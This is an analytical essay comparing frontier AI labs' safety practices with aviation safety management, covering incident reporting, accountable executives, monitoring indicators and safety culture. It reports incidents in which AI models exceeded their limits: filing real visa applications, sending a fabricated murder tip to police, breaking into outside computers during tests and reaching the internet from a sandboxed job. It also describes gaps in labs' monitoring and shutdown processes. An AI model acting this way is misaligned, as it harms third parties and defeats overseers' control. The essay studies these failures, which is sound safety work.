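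EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one visa application in May and the other 19 in August. In July, a different model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), these and related cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than earlier incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers. In aviation terms they were close to near misses, which a reporting system is supposed to catch.

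| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | First visa application |
| July | False police tip; Anthropic begins an internal audit and discloses three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests |
| August | Nineteen more visa applications; Anthropic publishes new precautions for cybersecurity tests |
| Early October | Anthropic notifies US officials |

The best time for a report was before the first application. Whoever built or ran the test might have seen that the practice page was unreliable and that the model could reach live websites. Together these facts create a hazard, because a model trying to finish a form may look for another copy of it. But neither is alarming alone, and an engineer in a hurry would probably just reload the page. A report could have prompted a simple control, such as blocking the real site or ending the test whenever the practice page failed.

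A report in May could still have prevented the other 19 applications, but someone had to know about the first. Pilots are present for their own near misses, but an automated test may run with nobody watching. Anthropic has said that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If it had read a random 5% of them, it would have had a 5% chance of seeing the single application in May. Its chance of seeing at least one of the 19 in August would have been 62%, assuming each came from a separate test (1 − 0.95^19 ≈ 0.62). Sampling is therefore much more likely to reveal an incident after it has been repeated than in time to prevent the repetition.

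The July break-ins were another chance to prevent the 19 visa applications that the model filed in August. With an SMS, they would have led someone to ask which other tests could reach live websites, and to warn the people running them. Anthropic's audit was a step in this direction, but it did not prevent the applications. In its August precautions, Anthropic also warned that agents often look for other ways to complete a task when the target is offline or the task is impossible, and it told outside testers to confirm first that each task could be completed. That is almost exactly what went wrong with the visa form, but the advice was for cybersecurity tests and came out on the last day of August.

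Large searches after the event can also miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search overlooked a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million. An engineer who knew that a particular test was connected to the internet could have told the searchers, in one sentence, where to look.

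The model itself might also report the problem. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic recommends first asking the model to try to escape from the test environment, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A lab could add a similar instruction to a form-filling test in case the page does not load. This would take little effort, but a lab could not rely on it. In the earlier break-ins, the models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic's preliminary view is that they may have interpreted evidence of the real internet as consistent with a simulation.

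How much a reporting system could have helped depends on several unknown facts. Neither Cross nor EconoTimes reports whether anyone noticed the May application when it was filed, whether an engineer had complained about the practice page, or whether the test ran in June and July. It is also unclear why there were so many more applications in August. An alert reviewer could have prevented most of the 19 applications if the model filed them over several weeks. If it filed them all within an hour, only an automatic control would have worked, because no person could have reported the first in time to stop the rest.

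US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the fake police tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic said it found the tip only in late September, while rechecking test results, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. On that account, most of the delay passed before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

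## Who would be the accountable executive?

Acting on a staff report may cost money, take engineers off a product or delay a launch. The staff who want to act may not have the authority to insist, as in Mylius's scenario of the delayed shutdown. Aviation rules address this by making one person answer for the whole safety management system and requiring that person to control the budget.

### Why the rule ties responsibility to money

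Part 5, as reprinted in LegalFix's *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel*, requires one person to have final authority over the certified operations, control their money and staff, and hold ultimate responsibility for safety, so a company can't divide the role among several people.

The accountable executive makes sure the SMS is working throughout the company, reviews safety performance, and orders changes when performance is poor. Other people can do much of this work, and lower-level managers may accept smaller risks, as a director did with the risk of the coding agent ruining training runs. The executive is still accountable for the system that allows this.

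The accountable executive appoints one or more managers to run the SMS from day to day. They coordinate it across departments, help staff find hazards, check that controls work and report back regularly. People in the industry usually call this role the safety manager. Under the FAA's current rule, all other managers must also advise the accountable executive on how the SMS is performing, so the safety manager is not the executive's only source of information.

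A safety manager may discover that the night shift has too few mechanics but usually can't hire more. If only the safety manager were accountable for safety, they would take the blame for a shortage they couldn't fix, while the executive who set the budget saved money at no personal risk. In the Washington case, only someone who controlled staffing could have given the Army brigade a second full-time safety manager.

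### Who decides at each lab

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of breaches, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and interprets the safety policy. After staff draft a Risk Report, the officer and the chief executive jointly make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. Under the current policy, the officer also oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", but this is weaker than controlling the budget, because the officer could object that the security team is too small and still have no money to enlarge it.

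In aviation's terms, Anthropic's chief executive is the natural accountable executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is a safety manager with unusual power. Joint approval may be a stronger check than an airline has, provided either person can refuse. But the approval procedure has no rule for disagreements between them, and an officer could find it hard to hold out against the head of the company. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report themselves if the argument about rivals' models plays a major role.

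OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. The *Preparedness Framework* defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A designated person would pass the tests in Part 5 only if they also controlled the money and staff.

OpenAI's separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, makes one company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes, but it seems unlikely that this board could move researchers in San Francisco onto safety work.

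OpenAI also gives several people the power to stop work. Its September guidelines let any one of several senior leaders veto a large training run. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These arrangements make it easier to stop something dangerous, but they don't establish who pays for the repair or who is accountable for a bad run that nobody vetoed.

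It is harder to tell who decides at Google DeepMind. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute could not work out which of the company's bodies can halt a deployment. Google DeepMind trains the models, but it belongs to Google, which puts them into its products. The person who controls the operations, the money and the staff may therefore be a Google executive outside Google DeepMind.

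### Why a risk officer is not enough

Stelling and colleagues looked in 12 companies' frameworks for an executive whose dedicated job was to manage risk. The median score was 0%, so at least seven of the companies got no credit.

Banks often have a chief risk officer, who doesn't run the business. This makes the role useful, because the officer's success doesn't depend on the next launch and they can more easily call it unsafe. But it also means they don't control the launch's budget or staff, so they are not an accountable executive in aviation's sense. A lab that appointed a risk officer would have someone closer to aviation's safety manager.

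The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, separates running a risky activity from monitoring it. It divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts and describes an arrangement that would normally satisfy the requirement:

| Responsibility | Who would normally have it | Closest SMS role |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | None required by Part 5 |
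| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research | Accountable executive, in part |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run that work, such as a chief risk officer | Safety manager |
| Assurance | Internal or external auditors | Safety auditors |

The code also requires a company's management to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This partly links responsibility to budget. Including computing power is sensible for a lab, because safety teams need it for their tests.

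However, the code allows several executives to share ownership. Suppose the head of research owns the risks of training and the head of product owns the risks of release. Neither might own the risks of a model that staff use internally for months before release. A lab could follow the code and still have nobody below the chief executive who answers for those risks, and the code does not require the chief executive to answer for them personally.

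### Who called the pauses of 2026

The labs stopped or delayed work several times in the second half of 2026. Decisions like these are an accountable executive's job, and the labs' explanations of them vary in how much they reveal.

| Pause | What stopped | Stated reason | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Time to harden research systems and extend monitoring |
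| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough | Better filters |
| Anthropic, November to January | Initial training of its next model | A higher standard of safety | Satisfactory progress by January |

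OpenAI did not name the person or committee behind the August pause. The dates suggest that somebody made a judgement before the *Preparedness Framework* required one. If the two-week pause was over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, but according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded only on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, so the break-in may not fully explain the early start.

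The accounts of the second pause are harder to reconcile. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported that the decision came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause began on 20 September because of the research model's internet access. The company may have stopped work in stages. It told Condon's news agency, the Associated Press, that it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, but did not say whose confidence would count. A signed and dated decision would have answered most of these questions.

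Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, personally announced its November delays. News reports partly merged three measures. Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models when Amodei disclosed the pause, according to a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. The third measure delayed the initial training of the next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

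This is closer to what aviation expects, because people know whom to question in January. But Amodei and colleagues still get to define "satisfactory", and none of these accounts describes the Responsible Scaling Officer's role.

### Is a chief executive the wrong person?

One objection to making the chief executive accountable is that they have strong reasons not to stop a launch. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, so Amodei, its chief executive, now has public shareholders to satisfy. He concedes that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real", though he thinks companies can also push one another to be safer. A safety chief with no stake in the next launch might make better decisions about it.

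Anthropic's delay is weak evidence against this objection. Ortutay reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish caution. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may also have affected the price.

How much Anthropic gave up is also disputed. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two are measuring different things. Six weeks could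 matter a good deal in a commercial race but hardly change when dangerous models arrive. Under either measure, the delay does not show what Anthropic's chief executive would do if stopping meant losing the lead for good.

Defenders of the aviation model can reply that nobody else in the company can both stop the work and pay for the remedy. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams stopped developing new features. In November, according to Nolan, Anthropic was moving more than 100 further employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. OpenAI's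 expanded monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models need to run. A risk officer could recommend any of this, but someone who controls the budget and staff would have to order it.

Outsiders can stop some of the work. In June 2026 the White House issued a directive against foreign nationals using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all users in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The intervention was crude and frustrated customers who depended on the models. A government can order a company to switch off a model much more easily than decide which engineers should make it safer.

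Both sides can be partly right, because a lab can make its chief executive accountable without giving them the only power to stop its work. An airline's accountable executive has the final say inside the company, but the FAA can still ground its aircraft. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of models and their internal training and use. Lifland agrees, despite expecting many problems, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public risks of their own work.

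A lab could apply the same idea internally by letting several people stop work but only one restart it. If the Responsible Scaling Officer halted a training run, for example, the chief executive could overrule the officer only in writing, with reasons, and the board would receive both the decision and the officer's objection before the run resumed. The chief executive would still face commercial pressure, but could not later claim that nobody had warned them. If the chief executive accepted the risk anyway, the board could intervene if it had the authority and the nerve.

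## How would a lab monitor risk between formal reviews?

When a director accepts the risk of one ruined training run a year, someone has to keep counting ruined runs, because the original estimate may have been wrong or the agent and its tools may have changed since. In an SMS, this work is part of safety assurance. The National Academies committee expects new concerns to emerge even after the most rigorous risk assessment, because some problems appear only in real operations and others build up over years as conditions change.

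When OpenAI let its staff use a new model that could work on long tasks, it found failures that its earlier tests had missed. Some of the model's actions looked acceptable individually but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use, and before restoring access it turned the incidents into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

### What an airline checks

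Airlines get much of their evidence from ordinary flights. In *A Future In-time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS) Perspective*, Ellis, Prinzel and colleagues describe Flight Operational Quality Assurance, a programme in which an airline downloads and analyses recorded data after a flight. Analysts look for *exceedances*, which are readings outside set limits. On the approach to a runway, for example, they check how far the aircraft strayed from its intended speed and from the radio beams that guide it down. Forty fast approaches to the same runway suggest that the procedure is hard to fly, while a single one might only be due to a gust of wind.

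Some patterns are too rare for one airline to detect in its own data, so many American carriers also pool their data through a system that the FAA manages. The system has taken more than 15 years to develop, according to the National Academies committee, partly because airlines and unions had to trust the rules on who could see which data.

A lab can miss similar patterns in its own records. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that one outside partner had built all four of the cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet. Someone reading a single transcript would have seen one faulty test, but counting incidents by supplier would have pointed to the partner. Any other lab that bought tests from that partner would have wanted to know.

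Analysts can only study what somebody decided to record. Flight recorders log the autopilot's mode but may not log the pilot's button presses, so it can be unclear whether the pilot or the automation changed the mode. A lab would have the same problem if its logs showed that an agent had gained a new permission but not whether a person or another agent had granted it.

Combining records is also hard. Analysts match what a crew said on the radio to the flight data only in special cases because it takes so much effort. This is a good argument for Anthropic's goal of keeping central logs of all critical AI development work. If the training, testing and security teams each keep logs in their own format, an investigator may spend days working out which events belong together.

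Flight data cannot show whether managers follow their own procedures, so airlines also do inspections and internal audits. The railway in the Lac-Mégantic disaster never did an internal audit of its SMS. An auditor at a lab might compare 30 permissions from the hazard log with what the agents can actually do, then read 30 closed alerts to check whether the reviewers had good reasons for closing them.

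### How large a rise should prompt action?

A *safety performance indicator* is a measure that a company tracks over time to see whether its risk controls are working. Any such measure goes up and down by chance, so the company has to decide in advance how large a rise deserves a response. ICAO's Safety Management Manual gives a statistical rule for this. The company calculates the average of its results for the previous period, such as a year of monthly figures, and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they normally vary. It then responds if any of these things happens:

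- one month is more than three standard deviations above the average;
- two months in a row are more than two standard deviations above it;
- three months in a row are more than one standard deviation above it.

Suppose a lab's monitor flags suspicious actions by AI agents, and the lab counts the flags per 10,000 runs, where a run is one attempt at a task. Last year's monthly figures were 17, 23, 15, 21, 26, 14, 19, 24, 16, 25, 17 and 23. Their average is 20 and their standard deviation is 4, so this year's alert levels, set one, two and three standard deviations above the average, are 24, 28 and 32.

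| Month | Flags per 10,000 runs | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| January | 21 | No |
| February | 29 | No: only one month above 28 |
| March | 22 | No |
| April | 25 | No |
| May | 26 | No |
| June | 27 | Yes: third month in a row above 24 |
| July | 19 | No |
| August | 29 | No |
| September | 30 | Yes: second month in a row above 28 |
| October | 21 | No |
| November | 33 | Yes: above 32 |

June's figure is lower than February's, but it triggers an alert because it continues a run of high months. A manager looking at each month separately would probably have worried about February and ignored June.

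An alert means that someone should find out what changed, which may not be the agents' behaviour. Suppose the lab finds that it extended its monitor from 60% of runs to all of them in November. If the monitor normally produced 20 flags before the change, the same behaviour would now produce about 33 (20 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 33). The agents are no worse than before, but last year's figures understated how often they did something suspicious. In future, the lab should divide the number of flags by the number of monitored runs, and recalculate its alert levels to match.

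False alarms should be fairly rare. If an indicator's monthly figures are independent and normally distributed, chance will trigger an alert in about 0.6% of months, or roughly once in 14 years. A lab with 50 independent indicators would get a false alarm every three or four months, which its staff could easily investigate.

The bigger weakness is that the rule compares a company only with its own past. The FAA's risk-detection system recorded an average of 390 close encounters a month near Washington's airport in the years before the 2025 collision. If the monthly figure stayed near that average, ICAO's rule would never have triggered an alert, however dangerous the route was. A lab therefore also needs a fixed ceiling based on its risk tolerance. It shouldn't wait for a trend before responding to something as serious as a model breaking into another company's computers.

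The lab also has to make someone responsible for responding to alerts. A team lead might have to explain any alert within a week, and a second alert in the same quarter might go to a director. A breach of the fixed ceiling would go to the accountable executive.

### Measuring harm and measuring safeguards

Counts of accidents, near misses and suspicious actions indicate harm, or events that could lead to it. Low counts are hard to interpret because the agents may be behaving well or the monitor may be broken. To tell which, a lab also needs indicators of whether its controls are working.

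| Possible indicator | What it measures | What labs publish |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions per 10,000 monitored runs | Harm or possible harm | Accounts of individual incidents, but apparently no regular rate |
| Share of runs monitored | Safeguards | OpenAI: which kinds of run need monitoring |
| Time from alert to decision | Safeguards | OpenAI: a 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts, and times for one incident |
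| Time from decision to stop | Safeguards | OpenAI: within 35 seconds for research jobs |
| Share of planted bad actions that the monitor catches | Safeguards | Anthropic: some tests of its internal monitoring |
| Safety fixes past their deadline | Safeguards | Apparently nothing |

Anthropic's contractor platforms show why it matters what share of activity a safeguard covers. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 until April 2026, the company did not run its biological-weapons filters on contractors' roughly 133 million conversations with its models. A count of dangerous requests blocked on those platforms would have been zero for 11 months, which might have looked reassuring. Measuring the share of conversations filtered could have exposed the gap in the first week.

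It would have done so only if the total included the contractor platforms. Anthropic had not considered them a source of risk, so a filter team working from its own list of products might have left them out and reported 100% coverage. The total should come from a separate record, such as the company's computing bills, which would include every conversation whether or not anyone thought it was risky.

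OpenAI has built a central system that could supply such a total for research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system as connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing. The lab could find gaps in its monitoring by comparing a list of these jobs with the list of jobs it monitors.

The published figures are mostly rules, targets and single measurements. Since August, OpenAI has required its expanded monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing this covered. Outsiders would need the measured share for each month to know how often OpenAI monitors what it intends to.

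Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further in one respect, because it proposes measures for regular use and gives a snapshot of the company's own results. The three measures cover how well Anthropic can oversee its agents' actions and intervene in them, the share of AI research that AI performs, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations track these measures. A regular series of results would let outsiders apply something like ICAO's rule themselves, which they can't do with a single snapshot because it doesn't show a trend.

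Any of these indicators could mislead once managers reward people for good numbers. If reviewers have to close every alert within an hour, they can meet the target by dismissing the difficult ones. Anthropic's reviewers were already dismissing some real problems when flagged training environments piled up. A lab that tracks review times should therefore have a second person recheck a random sample of closed alerts and record how many the first reviewer got wrong.

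### Who sees an alert, and who can stop the job?

OpenAI published a fuller account of its monitoring on 18 November 2026. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

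The purpose of monitoring differs somewhat by stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet, so it monitors for any sign that the model has escaped that isolation. During internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and watches especially for confidential information leaving the company. Before releasing its most capable models, it reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the models' behaviour has changed. After release, it also investigates users who may be misusing a model, sometimes by connecting evidence from several accounts.

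Detectors check the model's internal activity continuously as it produces output, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have the 30 minutes described earlier to dismiss the alarm or pause the work. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

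In an incident on 20 September, most of the delay came after a person had begun investigating. An agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The job stopped after 2.5 hours.

That is much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for deciding on its most serious alerts, though this alert may not have been one of them. Detection was quick, so most of the delay came from working out what had happened, deciding what to do or carrying out the shutdown. An average response time for the whole process wouldn't show which of these steps was slow. A lab that timed each step would know whether to improve its monitors, its instructions to staff or its off switch.

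OpenAI has since worked on the off switch. Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher never wrote a stop function into the program. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models also stop. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the remaining delay, which comes from a temporary store of permissions.

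Thirty-five seconds is short compared with 2.5 hours, but it doesn't include the time someone takes to make the decision. OpenAI has removed the human decision in one case. If its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically and pages the security staff. In September, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI eventually aimed to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, although people still made the decisions at the time. Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but this is usually tolerable for a training run because staff can restart a run more easily than they can undo a break-in.

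Anthropic relies heavily on checking records after its models have acted. Its August Risk Report describes automated "offline" monitoring of training, tests and internal use, along with evaluations of how well this monitoring works. Anthropic treats these checks separately from safeguards that can block an action, such as sandboxes, security around the models' weights and reviews of proposed code changes. Its February report had included informal monitoring by staff as they used the models in ordinary work. Offline monitoring resembles an airline's analysis of flight data more than a cockpit alarm. It can find a pattern across thousands of runs, but may find an individual problem too late to prevent the harm.

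Outsiders mostly see what labs choose to show them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument about its models' behaviour. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They could judge whether Anthropic's description of its monitoring supported its conclusions, but they could not examine the alerts themselves. Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators access comparable to its own risk assessment teams' access, which would let them check the company's description against its records.

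OpenAI did not give US lawmakers the logs they wanted after one of its agents broke into another company's systems, and Casar, one of the lawmakers, called the refusal "deeply concerning", according to The Next Web. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill then in committee, the secretary of homeland security could require a company to switch off a model after certain incidents. The secretary would still depend on someone reporting the incident, and probably on the company's own monitoring to detect it.

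### Shortening the delay

Airlines also face delays. Ellis and colleagues write that people have to collect and combine data from many systems, and that their findings then pass through a series of safety teams and management boards. By the time a board approves a new control, crews may have flown with the hazard for months. An airline can often tolerate this delay because its aircraft and procedures change slowly.

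To shorten that delay, NASA is developing an *in-time aviation safety management system*, an idea the National Academies recommended. The system would monitor operations, assess risk and reduce it before an accident happens. Its software would combine data from many sources and look for readings outside fixed limits, unusual patterns and *precursors*, which are conditions that are not dangerous in themselves but make a dangerous event more likely. The system is still largely a plan. NASA's vision for 2045 includes safety management that adapts automatically.

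People would still have to judge what the software finds, because an unusual flight is often safe. Ellis and colleagues describe active learning, a technique in which experts judge the cases from which the software can learn most. It separated important anomalies from unimportant ones about as accurately as a full manual review, with 70% fewer expert judgements. A lab with more flagged cases than its reviewers can check could try the same technique. But Ellis and colleagues warn that people can come to trust such software too much, especially when they can't see how it reached a result.

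Labs already act faster than airlines in some ways. An airline usually analyses a flight after it has landed, while OpenAI can detect a problem and stop the job during a run. Deciding whether a safeguard needs to change takes longer. If a lab updates a model every week and its safety committee meets monthly, the committee may be discussing a version that staff stopped using three weeks earlier. Frequent updates also make ICAO's rule hard to apply, because a lab may never have a year of figures for one model.

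Switching from monthly to weekly figures helps, but weekly figures vary more by chance. Suppose the lab in the example makes 10,000 runs a month, or about 2,500 a week. It would expect about five flags a week, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the agents became twice as likely to do something suspicious, a typical week would have ten flags, which is still below the highest alert level of about 12. A large lab makes far more runs, so this chance variation matters mainly for rare events, which are often the most serious.

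Evidence about a new model can take weeks to collect. In the earlier example, the infrastructure team wanted to know whether the coding agent edited files outside its task in more than one in 1,000 tasks. If the lab replaces the model behind the agent, it needs about 3,000 tasks without any such edits to be 95% confident that the new model is below that limit (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The agent makes 50,000 changes a year, so if each task involves one change, 3,000 tasks take about three weeks. A lab that replaced the model every week would never have enough evidence about any one model.

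One solution is to give the new model old tasks, since a lab could get through 3,000 of them much faster than new ones arrive. OpenAI does something similar before internal deployment, replaying records of work from Codex, its coding tool, to see how a new model tends to behave. Because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, the lab could also start each new version with fewer permissions, have an engineer approve its changes, and restore write access after it has done enough real tasks without problems. An agent whose model changed every week would never get its write access back, so the team would have a reason to change the model less often.

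## Can a safety culture be built and measured?

If an infrastructure team has to keep its coding agent on reduced permissions for three weeks, somebody will probably suggest skipping the wait. How the team usually responds is part of its *safety culture*. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) quotes a common definition, in which shared values and beliefs interact with a company's structures to produce "the way we do things around here". Values are hard to observe, so it is more useful to examine what people do when safety takes extra time, whether bad news reaches someone who can act on it, and whether reports lead to fixes.

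European aviation took up safety culture fairly late. Many people in the industry thought that good training, procedures and safety management systems were enough, until a runway collision in Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Lake Constance in 2002. After that, they saw a safety management system as the ability to manage safety, and culture as the motivation to use that ability.

### Training people and answering their reports

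Safety promotion, which covers training and communication, is the SMS component that deals most directly with culture. Useful training at a lab might give engineers a realistic problem, such as a serious alert on the evening before a launch, and ask whom they would call and what they would stop. The lab could then record how many answered correctly, which is more informative than how many attended.

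Safety promotion also includes replying to people who report hazards. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* gives three common reasons staff don't use reporting systems: the system is confusing, nobody follows up, or people fear that someone will use the report against them. A lab can fix the first with a better form, but the other two depend on what happened to people who reported hazards before.

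### Surveys, interviews and records

The air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL measures safety culture with a 48-question survey on eight subjects, including management commitment, just culture, communication and the handling of risk. Employees respond to statements such as "My colleagues are committed to safety". Organisations in 33 European states have used it, most of them more than once. Staff then discuss the results in confidential workshops, which help explain the answers and often produce the best ideas for improvement.

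The workshops are necessary because the answers can be ambiguous. A neutral answer may come from someone who is unsure, who thinks the question doesn't apply to their job, or who would rather not say, even in an anonymous survey. Researchers also distinguish culture, which is fairly stable, from *safety climate*, which is closer to an organisation's current mood, and a survey taken just after a round of layoffs might mostly measure climate.

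Survey results can also mislead when some employees don't respond. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 600 respond, and 540 of those say they would feel comfortable reporting a safety problem. The lab could report 90%, but the true share of all employees could be between 54% and 94%, and frightened people may be the least likely to respond. An average can also hide a problem within one team. The 20 people who run the most dangerous tests might all be afraid of their manager, but they would barely affect the average because they make up only 2% of the staff.

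Interviewers can ask for examples and notice hesitation, but they reach fewer people and can't promise the same anonymity. A lab should therefore compare what people say with records of what they did:

| What to find out | Records a lab could check |
|---|---|
| What people do when safety costs time | How often teams delay work for safety, and what later happens to whoever asked for the delay |
| Whether bad news travels upward | Share of serious problems that managers heard about from staff before a monitor or outsider found them |
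| Whether reports lead to repairs | Time taken to answer each report, and share of promised repairs that someone later checked |

### Boeing's attempt to change

Boeing tried to build a safety culture after two disasters, and outsiders have examined the results in unusual detail. Boeing resembles an AI lab more than an airline does, because it designs complicated products under commercial pressure.

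When the FAA asked manufacturers about safety management systems (SMS) in 2009, Boeing supported the principles but expected them to do little for its own safety and compliance. It mainly worried that new rules might disrupt systems that already worked. In 2015 it agreed to adopt an SMS as part of a settlement with the FAA over alleged quality and certification failures.

Boeing was still developing that system when two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* attributes the crashes to competitive pressure to put new engines on an old design, and reports that Boeing bypassed some checks on how the engines would affect the automatic controls.

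Boeing then made many of the changes a safety consultant might recommend. In 2019 its board created a permanent safety committee, and the company launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports. The FAA accepted Boeing's voluntary SMS in December 2020, and the system began operating the following June. Boeing also appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and taught employees about the SMS every year.

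On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an exit the airline didn't need. Eight people had minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that should have held it in place were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Boeing workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's staff could repair rivets. They should have created a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection after the plug was closed, but nobody did. Investigators found no one who said they knew who had opened the plug.

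Boeing had plenty of warning that its process for removing parts was unreliable. The instructions were more than 50 pages long and listed more cases in which workers didn't need to record a removal than cases in which they did. Boeing had substantially revised them 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, they came up in 16 compliance problems that Boeing disclosed or the FAA found. From January 2019 to April 2024, employees sent 35 reports about them through Speak Up, although some may have come after the accident. Boeing began a formal risk assessment of part removals in June 2023, three months before workers opened the plug, and had not finished it when the plug blew out.

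So senior managers had heard about the problem but had not fixed it. Another assessment, prompted partly by experienced workers who said newer ones needed more training, was also unfinished. The National Academies committee saw the accident as a failure to share knowledge between a supplier and a manufacturer, and warned that a company that outsources parts and labour still bears the risk they bring. A lab that buys its test environments from an outside partner is in a similar position.

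### What the panel and the investigators found

In late February 2024, about seven weeks after the accident, an expert panel that Congress had ordered in 2020 published its findings on Boeing. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* drew on more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures reflected the international and American SMS requirements, though one revision of the main SMS manual described its changes only as "Major Rewrite". Many employees didn't know what the SMS was for or what their role in it was.

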